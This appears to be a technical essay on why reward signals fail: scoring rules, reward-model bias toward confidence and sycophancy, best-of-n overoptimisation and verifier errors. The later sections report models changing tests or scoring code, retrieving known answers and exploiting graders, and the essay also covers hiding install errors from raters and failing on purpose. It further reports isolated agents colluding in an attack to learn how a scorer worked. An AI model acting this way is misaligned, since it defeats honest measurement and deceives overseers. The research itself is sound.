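The argument holds the prompt fixed because a reward model can score "certainly" higher after a question about the boiling point of water and "probably" higher after one about next year's election. But its score can't depend on anything the policy has learned that doesn't appear in the prompt or the output. If the policy has found a reliable document, quoting it may raise the reward, but an invented quotation would raise it just as much unless something checks the source.

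Many developers now score outputs against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria such as accuracy and clarity. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual reward as a weighted sum of one score per criterion. Each score is computed from the prompt and the output, so the sum also depends only on those two. A criterion such as "expresses suitable confidence" adds an outcome only if the evaluator checks the claim.

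Collecting reports from several agents doesn't supply the missing fact either. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves a related impossibility for payments that depend only on the agents' reports. If the agents agree to swap labels, saying "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes", a designer who knows nothing about their shared prior beliefs can't distinguish the swapped reports from honest ones.

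### Belief about the grader

The argument above assumes that the policy's information determines R(x, y), which is often false. Suppose an answer key is used to grade the earlier model, which answered seventy out of a hundred questions correctly and couldn't tell which were harder. The key is fixed, so the verdict on each answer is a function of the prompt and the output. But the policy can't predict how the verdict varies across the hundred questions, so the verdict can serve as an outcome, and the best stated confidence under the Brier score is still 0.7.

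That number is the probability of a verdict, which may differ from the probability of the truth. Let z be 1 if the grader marks a claim as true and 0 if the grader marks it as false. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a noisy stand-in for the truth by two error rates. One, e₀, is the chance that z is 1 when the claim is false, and the other, e₁, is the chance that z is 0 when the claim is true. A policy whose information gives the claim a probability p, and tells it nothing more about the grader's errors, does best to report

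q = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) · p.

| Probability that the claim is true | Best report, no errors | Best report, both error rates 0.2 | Best report, lenient grader (e₀ = 0.3, e₁ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

A strictly proper score thus elicits the policy's belief about the grader. That belief matches its belief about the world only where the grader is accurate, or at the one value of p where the grader's errors cancel. The grader needn't be right every time. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) scores forecasts before the outcome is known, using a generalised quadratic rule and a proxy for the outcome. If the proxy is correct on average given what the forecaster knows, the quadratic rule still rewards honest reporting. If the proxy is biased, *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018)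 adjusts the score to remove the bias.

That adjustment requires error rates that stay the same whatever the agent reports. These rates can easily change when a person reads the output before judging it, because confident wording may make a false claim more convincing. The output then influences the outcome it is scored against, as the forecast of a bank run did.

Graders differ in how facts enter their verdicts.

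| Grader | Where a fact enters | What an output must do to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Somebody worked out the answer beforehand | Match the stored answer |
| Unit-test suite | A computer runs the program | Pass the listed tests |
| Human rater | The rater knows or looks up some of the facts | Look right to the rater |
| Learned judge | Its training data contained some of the facts | Resemble outputs that raters approved |

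Someone can correct a faulty answer key or test suite by checking it against the task. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) treat a biased reward from unit tests or a proof checker as a mistake in the specification. They contrast this with a reward model, which is supposed to reflect what people prefer, so a bias in its rewards may accurately record the raters' own bias.

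A rater who reasons sensibly can still misjudge what a system did if she sees only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0, and a rater who sees no errors in the log thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the installation worked. Hiding the error then raises the value she assigns to a failed installation from 0 to 0.8.

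Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and observations determined entirely by what happened, training favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater. If that policy is worse than the best possible one, it makes its work look better than it is, spends effort on making a good impression, or does both. The gap would close if the rater knew exactly which policy she was judging and reasoned perfectly about it, though Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Such a rater would discount a clean log from an assistant that hides errors.

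### A proper score for one model becomes an improper reward for another

Developers usually fit a reward model with a strictly proper score, which can make the whole procedure look safer than it is. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and choose one. The reward model gives each output a number, and the difference between the two numbers is converted into a forecast of the rater's choice:

chance that the rater chooses y over y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))).

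This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard loss as minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. This is the log score with its sign reversed, where the reward model is the forecaster and the rater's choice is the outcome. If 70 per cent of raters choose one output over another, the loss for that pair is lowest when the rewards differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

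The policy's position is different. Suppose a publisher pays an analyst a log score for predicting which of two essays a panel will choose, and then pays the essay writers according to the analyst's predictions. The log score is strictly proper, so it gives the analyst a reason to predict the panel's choice accurately. The writers aren't paid by that score, so they have no reason to want accurate predictions, and they earn more for whatever the analyst expects the panel to like.

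Even a perfectly fitted reward model would reproduce its raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues examine pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's mistaken view and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and the data are unlimited, the fitted reward is higher on average for agreement if and only if the raters' average log-odds favour agreement.

Those log-odds can favour correction on average even when most votes favour agreement, so an auditor who counts votes can get the direction of the reward wrong. Suppose that in each of nine pairs 60 per cent of raters choose agreement, but in a tenth, where the error is glaring, only 1 per cent do. Agreement then gets 54 per cent of all votes, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the average reward slightly favours correction.

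The fitting guarantee is also an average over the training data. Suppose one training pair in 10,000 contains an unusual style of answer, which raters choose half the time but the reward model predicts they will choose 99 per cent of the time. The error adds about 1.6 to the expected loss on such a pair but only 0.00016 to the average loss, even though it makes the reward for that style 4.6 too high relative to the alternative. A policy that learns to write in that style gets the inflated reward on every answer. If the style is absent from the training data, the loss doesn't penalise the error at all. Training the policy makes high-scoring outputs more common, so it can move the policy towards outputs whose reward errors have little or no effect on the average loss.

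### "Certainly" and "probably"

Suppose a policy can write "The bridge certainly opened in 1932" or "The bridge probably opened in 1932", and the raters can't check the date. Seventy per cent of them choose "certainly" because it sounds better informed. A perfectly fitted reward model then scores "certainly" 0.85 higher than "probably". Only differences in reward matter, so the table sets the reward for "probably" to 0. It also shows the Brier score that the developer could use if she knew the date, with "certainly" taken as a probability of 0.95 and "probably" as 0.6.

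| Policy's belief in the claim | Reward model, "certainly" | Reward model, "probably" | Brier score, "certainly" | Brier score, "probably" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

"Probably" gets the better Brier score at a belief of 0.55, and "certainly" gets the better one at 0.95. The reward model scores "certainly" higher by the same margin at both beliefs, even though it predicts the raters correctly.

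The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this change but doesn't make the change depend on the model's belief. By the formula in the last section, training with a penalty weight of β multiplies the odds of "certainly" by e^(0.85/β). If the policy wrote "certainly" 10 per cent of the time before training and β is 0.2, the best policy writes it 88 per cent of the time, whether its belief is 0.55 or 0.95.

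Current reward models behave much like the one in the example. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including one at the top of a leading benchmark, on questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left others plain. All five models gave significantly higher rewards to plain wrong answers than to hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

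Fein and colleagues also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and recorded which label received the highest reward. The rank correlation between that label and the correctness of the answer was 0.35 for one reward model and practically zero for another. So the exception for graders that track the truth holds in part, and how much depends on which reward model a developer picks.

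Their test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, separates missing knowledge from misdirected reward. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user had expressed no view, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models scored the suggested answer above the right one in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Each model's earlier ranking had shown that it had the information needed to reward the right answer, but in these cases the user's remark changed the ranking.

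Fein and colleagues didn't train policies on these rewards. In 2024, Leng and colleagues had studied both reward models and the language models trained with them. They attached high or low confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models consistently scored the high-confidence versions higher, whether the answers were good or bad. They also compared two language models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the models stated a wider range of confidence before the training and mostly high confidence after it. In Leng and colleagues' own training runs, the standard method generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

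One of their remedies retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on answers raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. This lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The remedy uses the rater's choice as the outcome, so it rewards confidence that a rater would choose the answer.

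Their other remedy changes the reward formula, and the five-step test exposes a weakness in it. Let R̂ be the reward for the answer with its stated confidence removed, A the running average of such rewards, and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The policy receives

R̂ + 2 · (R̂ − A) · (s − 0.5).

This formula is a straight line in s, like the linear score. The best confidence is therefore 1 if the expected reward, given the policy's information, is above average, and 0 if it is below. An answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns exactly A, however bad it is. Even so, the formula gave better calibration than standard training in experiments by Leng and colleagues, which started from a reward that favoured high confidence everywhere.

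Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour sycophancy. For questions on which a user pushes a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

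The reward therefore favoured correction on most questions, and on those questions the same pressure made the model more truthful. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might favour agreement because a supportive answer may feel kinder or because the rater may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, they conjecture that there will be more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when users click a thumbs-up button.

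### Elicitation failure or approximation error

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem reward hacking is, and some treat it as a problem of incentives. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model of employees who neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure. The agent in the adapted model divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. It weighs each quality partly by how much the evaluation rewards it and partly by its real value to the developer. If the evaluation accounts for 80 per cent of the weighing, a quality that it doesn't measure gets only a fifth of its real weight. Wang and Huang conclude that every optimised system will put too little effort into unmeasured qualities, whatever its training method. They claim only that the system behaves as if it were maximising something, not that it literally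 does so.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) model each sampled answer as coming from a strategic agent with a private signal and beliefs about the other answers. On this view, sycophancy arises because a reward based on human preferences favors agreement, and a reward that makes honesty the best strategy should reduce it.

Others attribute reward hacking to approximation error. In their view, the reward simplifies what people want, and optimisation exploits the places where the simplification fails. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis* and describes reward hacking as the inevitable result of optimising through an information bottleneck. Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single estimate of the criteria. If this view is right, the natural remedies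 are better data and a reward that represents its own uncertainty, and the theory of scoring rules adds little.

We can separate the two accounts by imagining unlimited comparisons and a perfect fit, which would remove the approximation error in the fitted reward. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy would still hide its error messages, and in the bridge example it would still write "certainly". More comparisons from the same raters can't fix these failures, because the raters' judgements cause them.

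The approximation account explains other failures better. The no-outcome argument proves that some report must be wrongly favoured, but not which one. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model gave higher rewards to wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised correct answers for being long. The theory of scoring rules doesn't predict that reversal, or what a reward model will do with a style absent from its training data.

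The results of Mytsyk and colleagues also count against a purely strategic reading. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under all four payment schemes they compared, but only two of the schemes reduced sycophancy, so an equilibrium guarantee alone was evidently a poor guide to what training would do. They conjecture that the difference arose because the successful schemes reward rarer answers more, but they offer this only as a conjecture because they had just four schemes and one data set.

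Both kinds of failure can occur in the same reward model. An auditor can tell them apart by showing the original raters, under the original conditions, outputs that the trained policy now favours. If the raters dislike outputs that the reward model scores highly, the model has failed to fit their judgement, and new comparisons on those outputs should help. If the raters like them too, the auditor can show the same outputs to people who have the time and sources to check them. If these people disagree with the raters, the reward model has learned the raters' judgement correctly, but that judgement doesn't track the truth. The scoring-rule analysis applies to this second case, and fixing it requires information that the raters lacked.

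### When rewarding truth also rewards honesty

Rewarding true answers does much to encourage honesty when the grader knows the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most likely. If the grader is never wrong, the agent does best by answering honestly, however little it knows, because the answer it considers most likely has the best chance of being marked correct.

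Honest answers can still be false, as when the referee in the paper's example trusts linesmen who are wrong. A second referee wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores an accurate report and rules a good goal offside. The paper proves that if the available observations determine the answer, then above some level of capability an agent's best guesses are always correct, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof covers almost all environments in which the agent's answers affect only its reward, so it excludes forecasts that change what they predict.

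Whether a grader's mistakes spoil this depends on whether the agent can predict them. The paper calls mistakes *learnable* when, in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the grader's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The table of error rates includes both learnable and unlearnable mistakes. Suppose a claim has a 0.4 chance of being true. When both error rates are 0.2, the chance that the grader marks it as true is 0.44, so "false" is still the better answer. Under the lenient grader, the chance is 0.54, so the agent does better to say "true" even though it thinks the claim is probably false.

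Evenly balanced errors therefore harm plain assertions much less than they harm stated probabilities. For a belief of 0.95, the grader with error rates of 0.2 lowers the highest-scoring stated confidence to 0.77 but leaves the highest-scoring yes-or-no answer unchanged.

The paper proves that if the grader's mistakes are learnable, every agent that earns the most reward possible in training gives the answers the grader would consider true. It calls such an agent an *evaluation simulator*. The proof doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

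Even a grader who makes no mistakes during training can't guarantee honesty. Suppose engineers label code as correct or faulty, and the training examples are simple enough that they label every one correctly. A policy of saying whether the code is correct then gets the same reward as a policy of saying what the engineers would conclude. The two policies give different answers only later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineers to find. The paper proves that a training method that doesn't favor one policy over another when both do equally well in training may produce either one.

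The theorem shows that the bad result is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some policies over others because of the starting model, the order of the data and other factors, but nobody has shown which of the two policies they favour here. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its answers alone.

The same example shows a limit of scoring theory that would remain even if every reward were strictly proper. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only about forecasts that will be scored. If her employer pays her by Brier score on Monday and a flat wage on Tuesday, the theory doesn't predict whether Tuesday's forecast will be honest. A language model's answers to users after training are likewise unscored, so their honesty depends on how the habits it acquired under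 the reward carry over.

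## How training finds the errors in a reward signal

An error in a reward model or verifier does no harm until the policy produces an output that triggers it. Training can then reinforce that output without any planning by the policy. One example is the fake sorting program in the first section, which only stores the answers to its three test lists.

Suppose the policy starts out writing a working program 20 per cent of the time, the fake 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise a program that fails the tests. The verifier gives both passing programs a reward of 1. If training raises the probability of both by the same factor until the failures disappear, about 95 per cent of the programs will work and about 5 per cent will be fakes. The fake becomes about five times as common, although it never earned more reward than the working program.

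The amount of sampling determines which errors training can find. If the policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, 100,000 samples have about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. Ten million samples will almost certainly contain it several times.

Other kinds of optimisation find errors too. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a system trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. It learned which hospitals had more pneumonia cases and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that changing a prompt raised a model's score for explanation quality from 23 to 80 per cent. The model had copied the expected vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

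### Which rewards are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares a *proxy*, the reward used in training, with the true reward, which measures what the developer wants. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

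where J is a policy's expected reward. Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot just chooses which rooms to clean, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under this proxy. One that cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.4, but its true reward is 1.4, compared with 0.5 for the first robot.

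Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When all randomised policies are considered, two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Language models sample their outputs, so nearly every imperfect reward for them is hackable in this sense. The theorem shows only that there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and training may never make that switch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

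### Picking the best of many outputs

The simplest way to optimise a reward is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs from an unchanging policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the reward is an output's true value plus an independent error, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best of 100 outputs has an expected reward of 2.51 · √2, or about 3.5. Because value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of this on average, and the selected output's expected true value is about 1.8.

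| Outputs sampled | Expected reward of the winner | Expected true value of the winner | Expected true value if the developer could select on it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors. The true value's share of the gain in reward equals its variance divided by the total variance. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 3, that share is a tenth. The highest-reward output of 100 is then expected to be 7.9 above average in reward but 0.8 above average in true value.

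As n grows, the winner's reward exceeds its value by a larger amount, but the value still rises. Some errors do even less harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an error that adds the same amount to every output's reward doesn't change which output wins.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The true value rises in this example because the errors are normally distributed, which makes large ones extremely rare. An output could get a reward of 10 from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from an ordinary value and an error of 10. A value and an error both above 5 are about ten billion times as likely as an error above 10, so a very high reward is good evidence of a high value.

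Now suppose the errors have a *heavy tail*, so that an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. An error above 10 has a 1 in 1,000 chance, while a true value above 5 still has only about a 3 in 10 million chance. The highest reward will almost certainly belong to an ordinary output with a huge error. Among a million outputs, the largest error will be roughly 100. An output with a reward of 100 has an expected true value of about 0.04, hardly better than one chosen at random.

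Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward's errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected outputs falls back to the average as the reward required for selection rises. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit instead.

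*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when the true value has an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's expected true value approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of error, it levels off below the limit. With heavier tails than these, it returns to the average.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't rule this failure out. In the heavy-tailed example, an error above 100,000 has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁵. A policy that produced such an output once in every 10,000 attempts would raise its average reward by at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.002, compared with 3.6 for the best of 100. The quality of its other outputs would not change.

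However, training would never sample an output that rare, and Kwa and colleagues accept that their result depends on how training proceeds. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n sampling avoids this severe form of the failure for a broad class of reward distributions, because the selected output's reward can grow only as a power of log n.

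Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found that their rewards were consistent with light tails. They searched directly for text with extreme rewards and found none with a reward high enough to justify the KL divergence needed to produce it. These results are reassuring about the two models, which are both small by current standards. But the proof that light tails are safe also assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

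### Measured overoptimisation

Measuring the true reward throughout training would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the score the large model gave that policy's outputs, which they called the *gold reward*.

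The proxy's score kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward was approximately

d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for n up to 1,000, then checked it against results for n up to 60,000.

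Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. If the proxies' errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold reward would have kept rising instead of declining, so at least one of those assumptions must be false.

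In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tried values of n up to 8,192. The highest gold reward each proxy could reach rose linearly with √(ln M). This is slow progress, since increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

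Their theory gives an upper bound on the improvement,

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2aM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, and a is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the table above, because the highest of n standard normal draws is roughly √(2 ln n). By this formula, a developer should let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A larger K cannot raise the bound, and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

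For the smallest proxy, the data fit ln M almost as well as √(ln M), so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. Aouad and colleagues used no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted outputs from an existing policy instead of training one.

### When the true reward peaks

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied when such a peak occurs under best-of-n sampling. They proved that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n increases, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the *hacking threshold*.

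Plotting the average true reward of a policy's outputs at each percentile of proxy score shows where a turn comes from. A larger n shifts selection towards the highest percentiles. With n = 64, the highest-scoring output comes from the top 1 per cent nearly half the time. If the curve rises through most of the range but falls at the highest percentiles, the true reward first improves as n grows and then gets worse.

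As written, Khalaf and colleagues' theorem applies to any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward rises from 0.41 with one sample to 0.63 with three, falls to 0.29 with 25, and rises to 0.99 with 500, so it changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove a version that covers this case, in which the expected true reward cannot change direction more often than the curve of true reward against proxy percentile does. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem is correct when that curve changes direction at most once.

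Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n, the number of samples per prompt, is around 1/δ. So an auditor who has tested a reward model with 32 samples per prompt can't tell whether it is safe with 1,000.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes selection on tasks with right and wrong answers as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. With few samples, selection works well because right answers score higher on average. With enough samples, a wrong answer outscores every right one because wrong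 answers' scores vary more.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the selected answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

Yano and colleagues estimate the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

This gives about 7 here, but about 3,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25. The effect comes from errors that vary more for bad outputs than for good ones, and it doesn't require a heavy tail. A benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the right answer in a pair would not reveal the difference, because it tests only n = 2.

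In public data, this kind of failure was less common than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers to choose from per question. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, answers in the top eighth of scores were right less often than average, and all six involved the same coding task. One reward model did best when choosing between just two answers. For three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, even choosing between two answers reduced accuracy. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the specialised measure at predicting which pairs would fail.

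### How accepted errors spread

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, but reinforcement learning changes the policy that produces the next outputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this for training with a verifier in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They divide outputs into correct ones, errors the verifier accepts and errors it rejects, and assume that it accepts every correct output. The expected reward is then the probability of acceptance, so it stays the same if accepted errors replace correct outputs one for one.

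In the sorting example, training raised the probability of working and fake programs by the same factor, so fakes remained 1 in 21 of the accepted programs. Real training adjusts parameters that many outputs share, which can change this proportion. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are errors. Let s_C, s_E and s_R be the directions in which a change to the parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows exactly when

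(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q · ‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0.

They call the first term *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, training a policy to make more use of the tests might improve its ability to fake a pass more than its ability to solve the task. The term can also be negative, in which case favouring correct outputs over rejected ones also favours them over accepted errors.

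The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as that share grows.

The simplest case has a single prompt, one output of each kind, and a separate adjustable number for each output. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the share of errors grows if they make up more than half of the accepted outputs and shrinks if they make up less. The share of fake sorting programs starts at 1 in 21, so training would gradually reduce it. In a real model, the threshold may be much lower than half, and it can change during training.

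Accepted errors and correct outputs can both become more common at first, because both can replace rejected outputs. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose when errors started at 10 per cent of accepted outputs, rose and then fell when they started at 30 per cent, and fell throughout when they started at 50 per cent.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The researchers had designed the task to make the exploit easy and had included the exploit in the model's earlier training, so these figures don't show how often such failures occur elsewhere.

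### Why the training record can't reveal them

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that a developer will detect errors the verifier accepted if the training record contains only the prompts, the outputs, the verifier's decisions and quantities calculated from them.

The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted output is correct, while in the other some are errors. Training starts from the same model in both and makes the same random choices. The first outputs are therefore the same, and so are their rewards and the resulting update. The same holds for every later step, so the two training records are identical, and any alarm that goes off in one world also goes off in the other. By similar arguments, no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to identify which accepted outputs are wrong, or to make errors rarer during training without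 losing any correct outputs.

The growth condition assumes idealised training, in which the verifier never changes and the parameters follow the exact gradient of the expected reward in continuous time. Even then, it describes only the current moment. Real training uses noisy estimates, finite steps and often a KL penalty, so the condition is only a guide to it. The detection proof holds more generally, for any training procedure whose only information about correctness comes from the verifier.

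The proof rules out only monitoring that relies on the verifier alone. An engineer who opens the fake sorting program will see at once that it can't sort, because she knows what sorting means, and the verifier's decisions don't contain that knowledge. Moya and colleagues go on to show that checking even a sample of accepted outputs can help to correct the training.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

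Frontier models produce both accidental and deliberate exploits. Rogero cites a case from an OpenAI report that is close to pure accident. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on that reward mentioned these creatures more often. OpenAI then used some of those models' outputs to train further models, which spread the habit.

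Other cases involve tests of ability. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed examples of models cheating on evaluations. Some had changed the tests or the scoring code, and others looked up the answers. When one evaluator blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent, because the score then no longer measures the ability being tested.

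By mid-2026 such behaviour could account for much of a score. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. An AI auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. Instructions often did little to help. In a 2025 test by METR, an independent evaluator, a model hacked the reward in 80 per cent of attempts under the original prompt, 70 per cent when told not to, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

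It is unclear whether more capable models do this more often. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which more capable models did it less. There is more consistent evidence that their methods have become more sophisticated.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the most serious known case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark that unintentionally included some impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate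 solution and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway.

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long records, so some of their counts are approximate. The main finding doesn't depend on exact counts, because the agents often stated their aims.

### From habits to reasoning about the grader

As NIST observes, the reason for an exploit does not affect whether a score is valid. It does affect what happens after a developer fixes the grader. If a policy exploits an error only out of reinforced habit, the fix removes the reward, and further training should weaken the habit. A policy that reasons about the grader can immediately look for another error. Rogero describes agents that kept trying new routes to the answers as evaluators blocked the old ones.

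Earlier sections gave an example of each extreme. Tan and colleagues' models learned to fail on purpose under a reward formula they never saw, while Zhou and colleagues' models exaggerated their confidence as soon as the instructions described a reward for doing so.

A developer can tell these apart by changing what a model believes about the grader while leaving the grader alone. A habit should continue, whereas a policy that reasons about the grader should change its behaviour to match the new belief. According to Rogero, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research used this idea with OpenAI's o3. They trained copies of the model to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each preferred, then tested what the model did when those preferences conflicted. It strongly favoured the grading algorithm's preferences, and increasingly so as its training progressed.

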